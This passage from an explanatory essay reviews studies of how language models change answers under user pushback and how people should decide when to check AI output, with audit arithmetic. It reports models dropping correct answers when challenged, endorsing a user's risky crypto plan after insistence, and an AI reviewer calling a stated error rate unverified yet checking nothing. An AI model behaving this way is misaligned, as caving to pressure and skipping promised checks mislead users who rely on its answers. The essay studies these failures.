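Asking GPT-5.2 whether it was sure halved its accuracy, from 66.5% to 33.5%. When told "You are wrong!" instead, GPT-5.2 dropped only 30 right answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 93 of its 131 right answers. A user would need to know how a particular model responds to a particular phrase before drawing any conclusion from a change of answer.

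Saadat and Nemzer didn't test how often the answers would have changed without a challenge. Huang and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. They tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. On short moral scenarios, the models that changed their verdicts most in response to an opposing opinion were not the ones that changed them most in response to mild doubt. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 points, and mild doubt raised it by five. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of challenge raised Opus 5's rate.

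A change of answer after an objection is not a reliable sign that the model was uncertain. Objections had about 40 points more effect where a model's repeated answers were closely divided than where they were always the same. But most scenarios got consistent answers, and in the models most swayed by opinions, those scenarios still accounted for about half of the total effect.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where a changed answer is clearly better or worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. It showed numerical work in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six polite objections, compared with 15% without an objection, and it usually reached the right answer when it showed its work. Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without redoing the calculation. When a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, it abandoned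 right answers more often than wrong ones.

A new answer with fresh working is therefore better evidence than one with an apology, but it still isn't safe to accept the working unread. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), which exposed models to other models' answers, found that telling them to reflect before revising did not reliably prevent harmful changes. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models give too much weight to advice that contradicts them but not to advice that supports them, which may be one reason.

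### Arguing until the model agrees

Some users go further and tell the model what the answer should be. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this on nine older models with two-option questions, telling them that experts or most people favored one option without giving a reason. With only two options, objecting to one implies that the other is correct, so the results give *d* and *f* directly.

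| | Wrong answers corrected (*d*) | Right answers dropped (*f*) | Worth pushing if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% | 44% |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% | 50% |

On the moral questions, the models gave in to pressure about equally often whether it pushed them towards the benchmark's answer or away from it. Asking them to reason first raised both rates to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently cut both to about 17%. Neither instruction made the models clearly better at distinguishing the two kinds of pressure.

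The equal rates are less surprising given that the models' first answers matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, pushing it towards a label is no different from pushing it away from one, so the two rates should be equal. The low score is odd, since the newer models that Machidon and colleagues tested usually matched human verdicts on items from the same benchmark. The reformatted questions may partly explain it. People could also reasonably dispute the benchmark's moral labels.

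Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, studied longer exchanges about contested matters. In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against it, the user calls the model too cautious, and the model then endorses the plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted towards the insistent user's position in 73.2% of 198 such conversations, and GPT-4o in 81.4% of 100. Both models held firm more often when evidence could settle the claim.

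Moving towards the user's view was not always a mistake, because the researchers wrote a third of the users' claims to be broadly correct. Annotators judged that only 18% of Sonnet 4.5's revisions rested on a new reason, but the users had offered no new reasons, and the annotators counted unclear cases as giving in. The study is small and its conversations are artificial. Even so, if a model usually ends up agreeing with whatever the user insists on, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right.

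### Checks that work better

Checking a source can bring *d* close to 1 and *f* close to 0. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs against company filings. Each brief contained nine figures, and in some briefs Lijo had planted one error. With nine look-ups, enough to check every figure, the reviewer corrected all 25 planted errors it faced. With three look-ups it corrected 48%, and with one it corrected 32%. It also checked every figure in 20 briefs without errors and made no changes.

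According to Lijo's instructions, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 600. If *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, the checking rule reduces to *p* > *c*/*L*, so a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. Few questions have a source as definitive as a company's accounts, and a person may tire before the ninth look-up. But such a check would catch many of the errors described earlier, including the quotations that were not on the cited page but that Verma's models accepted.

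If there is no such source, the user can ask the model for the strongest case against its answer. In the earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, when the model's own answer was wrong, people who read arguments for both options were right more often. The user should look for claims in the opposing case that can be checked, because a persuasive argument can still be false.

Letting the model decide which case is stronger is risky. *Who Flips?* (2026) showed seven frontier models a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. They abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, depending on the model. The rate rose by seven percentage points on average when the researchers attributed the argument to the model itself, a situation similar to a user asking for both sides in one conversation. A second model is also a weak judge, because models often share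 errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models differed from the human label on the same 38 items of one test.

Users can also write down their own answer before reading the model's, so that a confident reply can't influence what they write. How much a disagreement should worry them depends on how accurate the user and the model each are. Suppose a question has two options and the user and model make errors independently. If the user is right 61.2% of the time and the model 88.4%, the model is wrong in only about 17% of their disagreements. If a specialist is right on 90% of some hard cases and the model on 55%, the model is wrong in about 88% of their disagreements.

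### When people give good advice too little weight

The 61.2% and 88.4% figures come from Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They analyzed 2,199 answers from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, saw an AI's response and then gave a final answer. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

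AI help raised people's accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. But people with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Under a rule that weighed each person's stated confidence against GPT-4o's record on the question, they would have followed it 92% of the time and been right 2.6 percentage points more often. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved.

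The same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for people using the Llama model. They could sometimes see from the model's explanation that its answer was wrong, but the rule didn't take the explanation into account. Telling everyone to trust AI more would therefore be a mistake.

These results can be reconciled with the experiments in which people accepted wrong answers too readily. A person who trusts a model about equally whether it is nearly always right or often wrong can make both mistakes. The order of answering may also have affected the results, because everyone in this experiment answered first and people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have already recorded. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether this reluctance played a part.

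### How many clean audits justify skipping review

Trusting an AI too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little, according to Lijo's mathematical model of checking. In its main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, a correction takes ten minutes, and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

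Let *k* be the average search time, and suppose the true error rate is *m* times what the reviewer believes. If the error rate is high enough that the reviewer still does some checking, the reviewer loses *k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per task because of the mistaken belief, including time lost later to missed errors. When *k* is five minutes, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall. One who believes it is ten times its true value loses about seven minutes. This comparison assumes that checking never spoils a right answer, so it doesn't justify asking "are you sure?" after every reply.

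Lijo tested over-trust by telling the AI reviewer that 3% of the briefs contained an error when 30% did. Skipping the check was reasonable based on the stated rate, which was below the break-even rate of 4.5%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. None got through when it was given the true rate. Adding a warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

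The experiment involved one AI model, not people, but it shows how much depends on the estimate of *p*. The safest way to estimate *p* is to audit a sample of answers. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance that *n* audited answers are all correct is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. Being 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5% therefore requires about 67 audits without an error, and being as confident that it is below 0.85% requires about 352.

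This standard is strict. A model with a true error rate of 2%, well below the 4.5% limit, would get through 67 audited answers without an error only about 26% of the time. A larger audit that tolerates a few errors would be less likely to reject such a model. The audited answers also have to be similar in kind and difficulty to the ones that will go unchecked.

### Who should carry the burden

Each quantity in the checking rule is easiest for a different party to know or change. Users often know best how serious a mistake would be for them, but few can audit 352 answers to find out how often a model is wrong. A company that provides the model to a hundred employees could audit that many if each employee audited four.

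These companies, known as deployers, can also make answers easier to check by linking each claim to its source, as the court assistant in the previous section did. Kong and colleagues suggest that deployers should decide whether to show AI advice at all. In their model, deployers should withhold the advice when the AI is weak and adds little to what the person knows, show it when the person and the AI do better together, and let the AI decide alone when it does better than the pair. They caution that their estimates come from paid online workers answering test questions and may not apply to medicine or hiring.

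Developers have the most control over *f*. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever dropped a right answer when asked if it was sure, so a model doesn't have to give in easily. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that training on users' ratings rewards agreement, and that fixing this requires changes to how companies collect those ratings, design chat interfaces and audit their products. Lijo adds that anyone who claims a model's work needs no review should have audits to support that claim. That is reasonable, because the seller gets credit for the time saved while the missed errors usually harm someone else.

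Users are still at fault when they skip an easy check. The New York lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked them up, so it was fair to hold them responsible. A patient usually has no easy way to check an answer from a clinic's chatbot, so the clinic has to test the chatbot on hard cases before patients use it.
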